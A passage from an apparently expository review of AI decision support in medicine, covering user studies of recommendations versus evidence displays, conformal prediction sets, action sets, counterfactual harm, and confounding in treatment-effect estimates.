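|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth, and lower is better. The group with evidence on all three prices did best, by a small but statistically significant margin, and took no longer than the others. In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Those with evidence on all three prices referred to it more often, while the others relied more on what they already knew about houses. These results support the first three premises, at least for house prices.

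How much showing all the evidence helps depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with the prediction group, people who saw all the evidence were 20.6 percentage points less likely to go along with a wrong prediction, but 6.6 points more likely to depart from a right one. At those rates, giving the prediction would lead to more correct answers if the model were right more than about three times in four, even if everyone who departed from a wrong prediction then chose the right price. This calculation is rough, since people may treat a more accurate model differently, but a hospital would have little reason to install a model that was wrong half the time.

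Evidence can also mislead as effectively as a recommendation. The correct price for one house was high, but all the model's evidence favored a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. All the participants chose medium, so the evidence determined their answer even though the model made no recommendation.

Benk and Miller (2026) studied a subtler effect in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Their 290 participants, also lay people recruited online, judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them misleading. The researchers had generated the AI's answers in advance with GPT-4, and 70% of them were right.

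Benk and Miller analyzed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates two things that a simple accuracy score mixes together. Sensitivity is the ability to tell a real case from a false one. The decision criterion is how much evidence a person wants before saying yes. Both come from the hit rate H (how often people say yes when the theme is there) and the false-alarm rate F (how often they say yes when it is not):

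sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose one radiologist flags 84% of tumors and 50% of harmless shadows, which gives a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of −0.5. Another flags 50% of tumors and 16% of harmless shadows, which gives a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of +0.5. They are equally good at telling tumors from shadows, but the first needs less evidence to raise the alarm, and so misses fewer tumors and sends more healthy people for further tests.

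| What participants saw | Decision criterion |
|---|---|
| No AI | About 1.16 (much evidence needed) |
| Recommendation | Lower by 0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and signs of uncertainty | Lower by 0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | Lower by 0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, no recommendation | Lower by 0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups. The criterion fell in every group that received a recommendation, even when the screen also had tools for exploring alternatives. In the groups given a plain recommendation or a recommendation with an explanation, the criterion fell further between the training puzzles and the test.

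Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, because a study that measured only accuracy would miss it. It is less clear whether the shift is harmful. Every group still had a criterion well above zero, so the recommendations moved people from extreme caution toward a neutral position. In medicine, a lower criterion means fewer missed diagnoses and more false alarms, and which of these matters more depends on the disease. The criterion of the group without a recommendation also differed about as much from that of the plain-recommendation group (0.10) as from that of the group with no AI (0.09), so the contrast between the designs is not sharp.

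The experiment supports the fourth premise better than the third. People without a recommendation kept roughly their own standard of evidence, but they did not decide better. Benk and Miller also report that "experts" were as susceptible as novices. These experts were lay participants who knew more about the task, so the finding does not apply directly to clinicians.

### A test with trauma clinicians

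In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers from six US health systems, many still in training. Each worked through 12 simulated cases based on the records of injured children. For each case, they listened to a spoken report of about a minute and a half, then had 30 seconds to finish answering. The researchers analyzed two decisions per case, whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical procedure. They chose cases in which at least one of these decisions was difficult.

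Each provider had 12 cases, three of them with no support. In three others, a display gathered the findings as the report went on and marked the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the AI system and set three of every 12 recommendations to be wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% confidence interval) |
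|---|---|
| Information and recommendation against no support | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |
| Information alone against no support | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information and recommendation against information alone | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Information with a recommendation therefore did better than no support, but the experiment does not show that the recommendation made the difference. The interval for the direct comparison includes both no difference and a doubling of the odds. Neither form of support slowed the providers down.

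The timing also makes it hard to credit the recommendation with all of the improvement. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with one, the provider had already answered before it appeared. In the other 274, providers changed a wrong answer to a right one only 16 times, which accounts for only part of the improvement. Answers that providers had settled on before the report ended were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was given, compared with 55% with information alone and 56% with no support. Some of that gap arises because the 64% group leaves out providers who later corrected a wrong answer, and some of it may be chance.

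Providers' comments only partly support Miller's first premise. Twelve said they ignored the recommendations, which fits the premise, but 18 said they took them into account, usually after reaching their own view, and several said a conflicting recommendation made them reconsider. One emergency physician found this useful even when the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A recommendation seen after a clinician has formed a view can therefore prompt the kind of reflection Miller hopes to get from evidence. A surgeon who distrusted the recommendations objected for a different reason, saying that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data".

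The study is only an indirect test of evaluative AI. The display summarized the child's condition, but providers could not pick a hypothesis and see the evidence for and against it. During the design stage, the researchers had tried a layout that separated evidence for from evidence against. The weak result for information alone suggests that a good summary is not enough, but Miller's fuller design remains untested in emergencies.

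### How separate pieces of information change clinicians' reasoning

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied how clinicians think when they treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatments were intravenous fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors) and drugs that remove excess fluid (diuretics). Guidelines leave much to clinicians' judgment, particularly how much fluid to give and when to stop treatment.

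The researchers first followed six intensive care teams on their rounds. They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while they decided on treatment for four complex patients, three with some form of AI help and one without. The software searched past records for the 100 patients most similar to the one on the screen and drew eight kinds of cue from them:

- features the patient shared with similar patients
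- features that were unusual among them
- a risk score, for example for death in hospital
- whether the risk differed with the treatment plan
- how often physicians had chosen a given plan
- whether most physicians had chosen the same plan
- the mere mention of a plan
- a recommended plan

Each screen combined several cues, and the researchers identified eleven ways cues influenced reasoning. Acceptance, where a physician without a plan adopted the one on the screen, was uncommon. More often, a cue confirmed a plan the physician already had or led the physician to adapt it. Some physicians rejected a cue and found better reasons for their own view in the process.

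Any mention of a plan could lead a physician to consider it, whatever the screen showed about its merits. For one patient, every screen mentioned diuretics, and 12 of the 19 physicians who saw a screen considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 gave the drug. Some of the screens did favor a plan, but software that names no answer can still steer a decision through the options it brings up, which is a problem for the fourth premise.

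For another patient, the software flagged a history of heart valve disease, which can make extra fluid dangerous. The flag prompted four of the five physicians who saw it to look further. They concluded that the disease had resolved and were willing to give more fluid, while none of the six physicians without AI gave this patient more than a liter. Some physicians doubted their plan when they saw that few colleagues had chosen it, and others felt reassured that either plan was reasonable when they saw no difference in risk between the two. The list of features the patient shared with similar patients had no visible influence.

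All of these findings come from physicians and concern their reasoning. The researchers did not measure whether the decisions were better. A physician who second-guesses a plan because few colleagues use it may be correcting an error or giving up a sound judgment about an unusual patient.

The Norwegian case study *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed a team for 18 months as it developed software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians used the software with nine infant patients, and saw each estimate only after they had decided on the infant's further care.

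The developers expected the clinicians to want a technical explanation of the model. At first they showed only the model's estimate of overall risk. For the second infant it was 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a few seconds of film several times. They built a graph of the estimated risk for each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the parts that had raised the estimate.

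With the third infant, the clinicians found a clenched fist at the point where the risk rose, and judged it a coincidence. The model gave the eighth infant a risk of 76%, although the clinicians thought the risk was low. The senior specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" The clinicians watched the video again, did a further assessment of the infant's movements and still saw no clear signs, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

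The graph met a need that Sporsem and colleagues call an evaluative requirement. Software must present its evidence and let users interact with it, so that they can form, test and revise their own hypotheses by comparing its output with their own assessment. The system gives a risk estimate, so it is not evaluative AI in Miller's strict sense, but clinicians can examine the estimate piece by piece. The study included only nine infants, too few to show whether the clinicians' judgments became more accurate, so it is evidence about trust and use. The clinicians also judged each infant before seeing the system's output, which protected their independence at least as much as the graph did.

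### Time, effort and the wish for an answer

Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person responsible has time to explore. Much of medicine doesn't meet those conditions. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with a plain one. A clinician who makes dozens of decisions a day would struggle to fit in a similar increase. Evidence or information added no time in Le and colleagues' house-price task or the trauma experiment, but in both, the software simply displayed the material. Some of the extra time in Benk and Miller's study probably came from choosing hypotheses and calling up the evidence for each, which is what gives users control in Miller's design.

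Clinicians may also ignore the evidence. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations might do this, and that people tend to dislike tools that demand more thought. He argues that they have more reason to use evaluative AI because it follows the way they already reason. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for both views. The researchers watched 12 clinicians work on complex cases with AI. Left to themselves, the clinicians mostly used a chatbot to look up facts or confirm what they thought, and moved on once they had found one useful detail. They engaged more deeply after the researchers asked them to write a referral note to a specialist and use it as the prompt, and when diagrams laid out the AI's reasoning. The study was small and did not measure decisions, but it suggests that engagement depends heavily on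 how the software fits into the work.

Many clinicians want a recommendation. In the survey that preceded the trauma experiment, 17 of 19 physicians thought the system should show recommended interventions, and one complained that a display of "medium risk" would leave the question "is it recommended, or is it not?" There is a serious argument for giving clinicians a recommendation. If the software is often right where the clinician is wrong, as the experts in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult found, withholding its conclusion protects the clinician's control but makes care worse for some patients.

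One option Miller lists is a compromise in which the software lets users reach their own answer and steps in only if it disagrees strongly. This would keep the user's first judgment independent and still catch some errors. In the trauma experiment, recommendations also often came after a first decision, but they appeared whether or not the system disagreed.

Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, go further and propose that the software rank the hypotheses. Each finding, diagnosis and treatment is a node in a diagram, and links show which nodes support or oppose others. In their made-up example of a patient with a fever and a cough, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both score 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways scores 0.31. A clinician who disagrees can change the weight of a finding or add new evidence, and the software recalculates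 the ranking.

A ranking gives users more of an answer, but it also brings back much of what Miller wanted to remove. Miller warned in 2023 that showing probabilities could make people fixate on the likeliest option, and the top place in a ranking could do the same. Yin and colleagues regard the ranking as the system's view, not a decision, and rely on users being able to contest it, but they have not tested whether users would. They also leave open whether small changes in the weights could reverse the order, which matters when two treatments are tied.

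Several physicians in the sepsis study found it frustrating when the software showed them treatments that no reasonable colleague would choose. If physicians would choose only between A and B, one asked, "why do I even have to look at C and D?"

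## Narrowing the options

The sepsis physician who saw no point in looking at treatments C and D wanted a shorter list. Software can produce two main kinds of short list. A prediction set is a list of diagnoses or labels built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. An action set is the subset of possible actions that a system allows or shows at a given moment. Either can be binding, so the user must choose from the list, or advisory, so the user may choose something else.

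In several experiments, people made better choices when software removed some of their options. But a shorter list also leaves out the right answer more often.

### How to build a prediction set

The standard method is conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its most common form. This form needs a model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and a calibration set of past patients whose true diagnoses the clinic knows and whose records were not used to train the model. Suppose a clinic has 99 such patients and wants lists that contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time.

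1. Run the model on each of the 99 patients and note the probability it gave to the diagnosis that turned out to be true.
2. Subtract that probability from 1 to get the patient's score. If the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.05. If it gave only 0.10, the score is 0.90, so a high score marks a case that the model handled badly.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90, which is the 90th smallest. This is the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.82.
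4. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis that scores 0.82 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.18.

Suppose the model gives a new patient's four possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08. That patient gets a list of two.

| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| C | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
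| D | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model produces a high cut-off and long lists, but the lists still contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time.

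The length of the list depends on how the model distributes probability among the diagnoses. With a cut-off of 0.18, a patient whose most likely diagnosis has a probability of 0.95 gets a list of one, and a patient with five diagnoses at 0.20 each gets all five. If no diagnosis reaches 0.18, the list is empty, and the designer needs a fallback, such as letting the user choose from all the diagnoses.

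A list of several diagnoses can show what to test next. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) applied the method to classifying cancers. When the model's single best answer was wrong, the list contained the right one 79.7% of the time. One patient's list had three breast cancer subtypes that differed mainly in HER2, a protein that helps determine which drugs will work, so the obvious next step was another HER2 test.

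### An average over patients

The 90% is an average over patients, so it does not mean that this patient's list of two has a 90% chance of containing the correct diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe the method as giving "individualized" uncertainty.

The average can hide very poor results for a small group. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 patients belong to a common group and 50 to a rare one. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 893 patients in the common group and 7 in the rare group, they are right for 900 patients, which is the promised 90%. But the rate is 94% in the common group and 14% in the rare one.

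One remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, as *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) does in classifying Parkinson's disease and similar disorders. The software ranks the past patients with each diagnosis separately, so that the lists reach the target for rare diagnoses as well as common ones. This takes more data, since a 90% target requires at least nine past patients with each diagnosis. With fewer, the formula gives no usable cut-off, and the software has to put that diagnosis on every list.

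Even the overall rate depends on which past patients happen to be in the calibration set. With 99 patients, a clinic that aims for 90% could easily get 87% or 93% over the long run. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) therefore argues that guarantees about the particular calibration set in use matter more in practice, and considers the method valuable when that set is large enough.

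Guarantees about rare, serious errors need even more data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a method for limiting severe wrong actions instead of missed labels, and tests it in three medical imaging settings. The data supported an overall limit of 5% for COVID-19 images and for skin lesions, but included too few severe cases to support a limit of 1% in any setting, even if the method had made no errors.

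The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from the old ones, for example because the clinic has started treating children or bought a different scanner. A list can also meet its target without being very useful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists with the labels that several experts had given to the same cases. The lists reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

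### Action sets

Treatment is often a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, propose a way to shorten the list of actions at every step. An AI agent trained on the task scores each available action by how well things are likely to go afterwards, and the software scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. It then keeps the best action and every other action that satisfies

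score + small random boost ≥ best score − ε

where ε is a margin that the designer sets. Suppose four actions score 1.00, 0.93, 0.70 and 0.20. Leaving aside the random boost, a margin of 0.1 keeps two of them and a margin of 0.4 keeps three. The margin therefore sets how much choice the person has. At 0, only the AI's favorite remains and the person has no choice, and at 1 every action remains.

No formula gives the right margin, so the researchers tune it by having people work with lists built at different margins and keeping the margin that leads to the best outcomes. The random boost makes average results change smoothly with the margin, which allows an efficient search. The search algorithm tests the midpoint of each half of the range, discards any stretch that does clearly worse, halves the remaining stretches and repeats. Because the range runs from the AI's own choice to a completely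 free choice by the person, the best margin cannot do worse on average than either.

The researchers tested the method on 1,600 people recruited online. Each played ten rounds of a game in which a wildfire spreads over a map of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the final score is the number of healthy tiles left. The software faded burning tiles outside the action set, and players could not select them. At margins of around 0.1, players did about 30% better than people without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone.

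The AI alone also did far better than unaided players. From these percentages, letting the AI play alone would have produced at least nine-tenths of the improvement, and the players' own choices added the rest. The researchers argue that combining people and software is especially worthwhile when people know things that the software cannot easily record, such as what a doctor learns from talking with patients. Their game involved little such knowledge, so it may understate what a clinician could add. It also had an unambiguous score, which medicine often lacks.

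### Binding and advisory lists

The wildfire players could not choose anything outside their lists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people do at least as well with an advisory list, which they can ignore when they see that it is wrong. In the study, 2,751 members of the public gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photographs, each showing one of 16 kinds of thing, such as a chair, a bear or a bicycle. Without help, people were right 76% of the time, and the model that produced the lists was right 85% of the time.

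In the binding version, people could pick only from the prediction set. The advisory version added an "Other" button that let them give any other answer. People did better with the binding version at every coverage target that gave competitive results.

The researchers explain this with two counts from the advisory version. People sometimes gave the right answer when the list lacked it, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the list contained the right one. These counts exaggerate the harm done by letting people leave the list, because some of the wrong answers were also on the list and a binding list would not have prevented them. But the direct comparison between the two versions, which doesn't depend on the counts, favors binding lists.

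*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives the general argument for making lists binding. An advisory list works well only if users learn when to trust it, and research on single recommendations has not found a reliable way to teach this. Users of a binding list don't have to decide when to trust it, and the designer controls how often it misleads them.

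The designer still has to choose how long the lists should be. In the photograph study, people did better with shorter lists when the right answer was on them, except on easy photographs. Lists designed to include the right answer 99% of the time would be long and help little, while an 80% target would give short lists that make a right answer impossible one time in five. The best target is in between, and the researchers find it by testing people, as they do with the margin for action sets.

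Advisory lists can also help. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with 450 members of the public and published their analysis plan in advance. People did one of three tasks: recognizing an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and others saw a prediction set, which varied in length and contained the right answer about as often as the top three did. Everyone could see all the possible answers and choose any of them.

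People gave more right answers with prediction sets than with either alternative in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets and 55.4% with the top three. When the researchers repeated that task with slightly longer prediction sets, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The lists did not consistently make people faster.

People gained most when the list had a single item. Such a list is effectively a recommendation, so part of the benefit probably came from giving people a firm recommendation only when the model was fairly sure. If people had to choose from the list, a single item would leave them no choice, so they would have the least control when the model was most confident, even if it was wrong.

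In the trial, people with lists also tended to do worse than people without help when the model was poor at recognizing a kind of object, such as bandages or batteries. The same could happen in a clinic with the rare groups for whom the lists fall far short of 90%. In the emotion and naming tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people who used its lists, so those tasks would not need a person if accuracy were all that mattered.

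### When the list leaves out the right answer

If people must choose from a list that omits the right answer, they will make a mistake even in cases they would have got right without help. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and propose a way to limit it.

Nobody can observe the same person facing the same case for the first time both with and without a list, so the method assumes that removing other options never turns a right choice into a wrong one if the right answer is on the list. The list then causes harm in exactly those cases where the person would have been right without it and the right answer is missing from it. A hospital can count these cases in records of clinicians working without the tool, before the tool puts any patient at risk.

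The rule for choosing the cut-off resembles the one for conformal prediction. The designer makes the lists long enough that

(number of harmed past cases + 1) / (number of past cases + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 99 past patients and a 5% limit, the lists may leave out the right answer in at most four of the cases that clinicians got right on their own.

When the researchers applied this to the distorted photographs, every setting that removed any options caused some harm. A limit of 1% ruled out the settings that gave people the highest average accuracy. The assumption also can't be checked directly. Experiments can check a weaker version, but it gives only lower and upper bounds on the harm, which are often far apart.

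A rise in average accuracy can therefore hide losses. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases, a binding list leads clinicians to correct 120 diagnoses they would have got wrong and to miss 20 they would have got right (again, the figures are invented). One hundred more patients get the right diagnosis, but 20 would have been better off without the software. The method also counts all wrong answers as equally bad, though a missed melanoma is far worse than a missed wart.

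An example from De Toni and colleagues shows how much average accuracy can differ from good care. Three diagnoses have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The expert cannot recognize the most likely one, so when it is the true diagnosis, the expert picks one of the three at random. When either of the others is true, the expert identifies it correctly 60% of the time and otherwise mistakes it for the most likely one. With all three on the list, the expert is right 49% of the time.

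The most accurate list leaves out the most likely diagnosis. The expert never confuses the other two, so accuracy rises to 60%. Conformal prediction would never produce this list, because it never includes a diagnosis while leaving out a more likely one. De Toni and colleagues conclude that conformal lists are not the best possible, and prove that finding the best list is in general computationally intractable. They offer an approximate method that beat conformal lists in simulations. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, also use simulations to extend binding lists to several experts at once.

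In a clinic, however, the "best" list in this example would guarantee a wrong diagnosis for two patients in five, including about 13 in every 100 whom the expert would have diagnosed correctly without the list. This is a good reason to doubt that average accuracy is the right goal for a medical list.

### From diagnosis to treatment

Conformal prediction's 90% guarantee does not carry over from diagnoses to treatments, because it depends on past cases with a known right answer. A biopsy can show whether a lesion was melanoma, but no one can tell from the record whether a person with severe knee arthritis should have had surgery. The record shows which treatment the patient had and how it went, not how the alternative would have gone. In a preference-sensitive decision, there may be no single right answer.

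A developer could avoid the problem by counting whatever clinicians chose in the past as the right answer, but the lists would then only predict what clinicians usually do. They would contain the treatment the clinician would have chosen anyway 90% of the time. Lists built from the records of the Rapid City surgeon who did not offer breast-sparing surgery could meet that target every year without ever including the operation.

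*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) makes the same point about software that drafts X-ray reports, that a guarantee holds only relative to what counts as an acceptable answer. Automatically comparing a draft with an existing report can penalize a correct finding that the report omitted, so the researchers had radiologists judge the drafts against the image.

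When the best treatment is hard to define, software can narrow the diagnosis and leave the treatment open. It can also limit something clinicians find easier to define, such as the rate of seriously wrong actions, as *Certify, Report, or Refuse* does. Action sets need no true label, only a score for how well each action turns out. The wildfire game has such a score, but in the knee case someone first has to decide how much a year of less pain counts against the risk of an infection. Without that kind of judgment, software can drop only some of the options.

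Even for diagnosis, the best way to use a list is not well defined. Hullman and colleagues point out that an accurate probability for each diagnosis is all a clinician needs to weigh the possible mistakes, but a list does not show which of its diagnoses is more likely. For example, the list of two in the table above does not show that diagnosis A is more than twice as likely as diagnosis B.

Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might fill this gap. Suppose a clinician initially puts the chances of diagnoses A, B and C at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and software with a 95% target returns a list with only B and C. A clinician who combines the list with those starting chances will put B at 63%, C at 32% and A at 5%. Another might rule out A and give B and C 50% each. Neither method is strictly correct, but people may well use either, and the same list could lead them to different treatments.

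Kiyani and colleagues (2025), whose work Hullman and colleagues discuss, proved that people who know only the set of listed diagnoses and want to guard against the worst outcome have a best strategy. The strategy is to find the worst result each action could have if any of the listed diagnoses were true, then take the action whose worst result is least bad. If the list contains melanoma and a harmless mole, the worst result of sending the patient home is an untreated cancer, and the worst result of a biopsy is a small scar, so under this strategy the clinician would do the biopsy.

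Such caution suits many diagnostic decisions but is less suited to choosing between knee treatments, because patients who always guarded against the worst case would rarely accept an operation, even if it was likely to relieve a lot of pain.

Hullman and colleagues concede that people may not make ideal use of probabilities either, so the lack of a perfect strategy for using lists is not in itself a reason to reject them. In interviews by Lu and colleagues in 2022, some clinicians said they would use a list to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, and others said they would use one to identify patients who should stay in the hospital.

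### From members of the public to clinicians

The people who did better with less choice were members of the public labeling photographs or playing a game, and in both studies the software outperformed them when they worked alone. A binding list helps when people who would choose something outside it are wrong more often than right. That may not be true of a specialist who knows how the patient reacted to a drug five years ago, or who has just heard something in the consultation that isn't in the record. Hullman and colleagues note that when people have knowledge the model lacks, a probability calculated without it can lead them to a worse decision. A similar problem arose in real care when the nearly hard stop for warfarin delayed treatment that some patients needed.

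Jain and colleagues, cited by Straitouri and colleagues, studied a Google tool that suggests a list of possible skin conditions from photographs and the patient's history. Physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnosis in one of every eight to ten cases. This shows that clinicians can benefit from a list, but not that requiring them to choose from it would help.

*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes omission errors, in which physicians reject a correct diagnosis that the AI suggested, from commission errors, in which they accept an incorrect one. Requiring physicians to choose from the list prevents omission errors when they would otherwise have gone outside it, but makes commission errors unavoidable when the correct diagnosis is missing.

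Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with medical doctors and note that these would be expensive, since even their study with members of the public cost £7,150. Without such studies, the case for binding lists in clinics rests on the assumption that doctors who depart from a list make the same kinds of mistakes as members of the public looking at distorted photographs.

### Options that nobody sees

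Clinicians cannot choose an option left off a binding list, and they can choose one left off an advisory list only if they think of it. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people chose an answer from the prediction set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, almost exactly as often as they had been told it would contain the right one (94%, 92% and 98%). Every possible answer was still on the screen in that trial, whereas a clinician who sees only the short list would have to remember the other options.

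Defenders of lists can reply that clinicians also narrow the options without software. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions remotely, has little time for each patient, and may think mainly of conditions seen in the past few weeks. The surgeon in Rapid City left out an operation without using software. Software can also add options, so a list should be compared with what the clinician would otherwise have considered, which is rarely every option.

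This reply is strong, but it leaves out a difference of scale. Clinicians have different blind spots, so a second opinion can often correct them. If a hospital network installs one list everywhere, any option it omits is lost to every patient, and a second doctor in the network will use the same list.

A partial solution may be to keep dropped options visible, as the wildfire game did with tiles that players could not select. Clinical software could gray out these options, give the reason for each and let the clinician restore any of them. The list would then be advisory, which might lose some of the accuracy that binding lists gave in the photograph study, but mistakes in the list would be easier to notice. In the knee case, a screen that offers surgery and exercise could also state that the software left out injections because an earlier one had not worked. The patient could then mention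 that it had helped for a few months.

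## Estimating what each option is likely to do

However many options are listed, someone still has to estimate what each would achieve. For example, a patient's chance of having much less pain a year after a knee replacement is easy to confuse with the share of past knee replacement patients who had that result. Surgeons selected those patients for the operation, so their results may not apply to someone no surgeon has assessed yet.

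A choice between options depends on the treatment effect, which is the chance of a good result with the treatment minus the chance without it. A prognosis instead forecasts how a patient will do under the care such patients usually get. For example, the AI agent in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) estimates the probability that a patient in the emergency department will die within 7, 30 or 90 days. This estimate can help a family prepare, but it does not show which treatment would lower the risk.

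### Why raw comparisons mislead

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 people with severe knee arthritis, half of them fit and half frail (all the figures are invented).

| Patients | Improved with surgery | Improved without surgery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fit | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 points |
| 100 frail | 8 of 20 (40%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 15 points |
| All 200 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 points |

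Software that only counted the records would show an 80% chance of improving with surgery and 30% without, a difference of 50 points. But if patients within each group are otherwise alike, surgery adds 40 points for fit patients and 15 for frail ones. The raw difference is too large because surgeons operated on most of the fit patients and few of the frail ones, and fit people do better with or without surgery. Statisticians call fitness a confounder here because it affects both who gets the treatment and how they do afterwards. A frail patient who agreed to surgery because of the 80% figure would have only a 40% chance of improving.

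A randomized trial solves this by assigning treatment by chance. If half of each group had surgery, 65% of the surgery patients and 37.5% of the others would improve, a difference of 27.5 points. This average is correct, but it is too low for fit patients and too high for frail ones, so the trial needs enough patients to report the groups separately. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) points out that trials are often small and have strict entry rules. A trial that admitted only fit patients would give no direct evidence about frail ones.

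Researchers can use causal methods to try to get the same answer from ordinary records. One method gives more weight to patients who got a treatment that was unusual for people like them. In the example, 80% of fit patients had surgery, so each fit patient who had surgery counts as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 patients. Only 20% of frail patients did, so each of those counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The number who improved with surgery becomes 72 × 1.25 + 8 × 5 = 130 out of 200, or 65%, as in the trial. The same calculation gives 37.5% without surgery.

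This works only because the records show who was fit. If surgeons judged frailty by watching patients walk into the room and never wrote it down, the software could not correct for it, however many records it had. van Geloven and colleagues give a real case from New Zealand, where researchers built a model of heart disease risk from the records of more than 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%, which drops to 8% if the user changes the entry to show that she does not take the drugs. People on these drugs have often had high blood pressure for years, and the model did not include that history, so the lower figure is not a reason for her to stop taking them.

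Including more factors can also make an estimate worse. An analysis of the records of over 17 million British adults adjusted for many conditions and found that smokers had a lower risk of death from COVID-19 than non-smokers. Smoking causes some of those conditions, such as lung disease, so adjusting for them probably hid part of its harm. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers at first took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

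Newer systems rank treatments by their estimated effect, and the same limits apply. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from the records of 587 people with ovarian cancer. Its training method reduces the influence of recorded factors that guided doctors' past choices, but Qin and colleagues note that it does not remove bias from unrecorded ones. They report more than twice the predicted benefit of the best standard method they tested. However, they measured benefit in a simulation that the system had learned from the same kind of records, so the result does not show that patients would do better.

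### Calibration and discrimination

One of the two ways developers usually test predictions is calibration, or how closely the estimates match what happens. If 100 patients are each given a 70% chance of improving, about 70 of them should improve. If only 50 do, the estimates are too high.

Discrimination is how well estimates separate patients who will have different outcomes. Suppose two patients who improved had estimated chances of improving of 80% and 60%, and two who did not had estimates of 70% and 30%. Pairing each patient who improved with each who did not gives four pairs. The patient who improved had the higher estimate in three of them, so the discrimination score, called the area under the curve (AUC), is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

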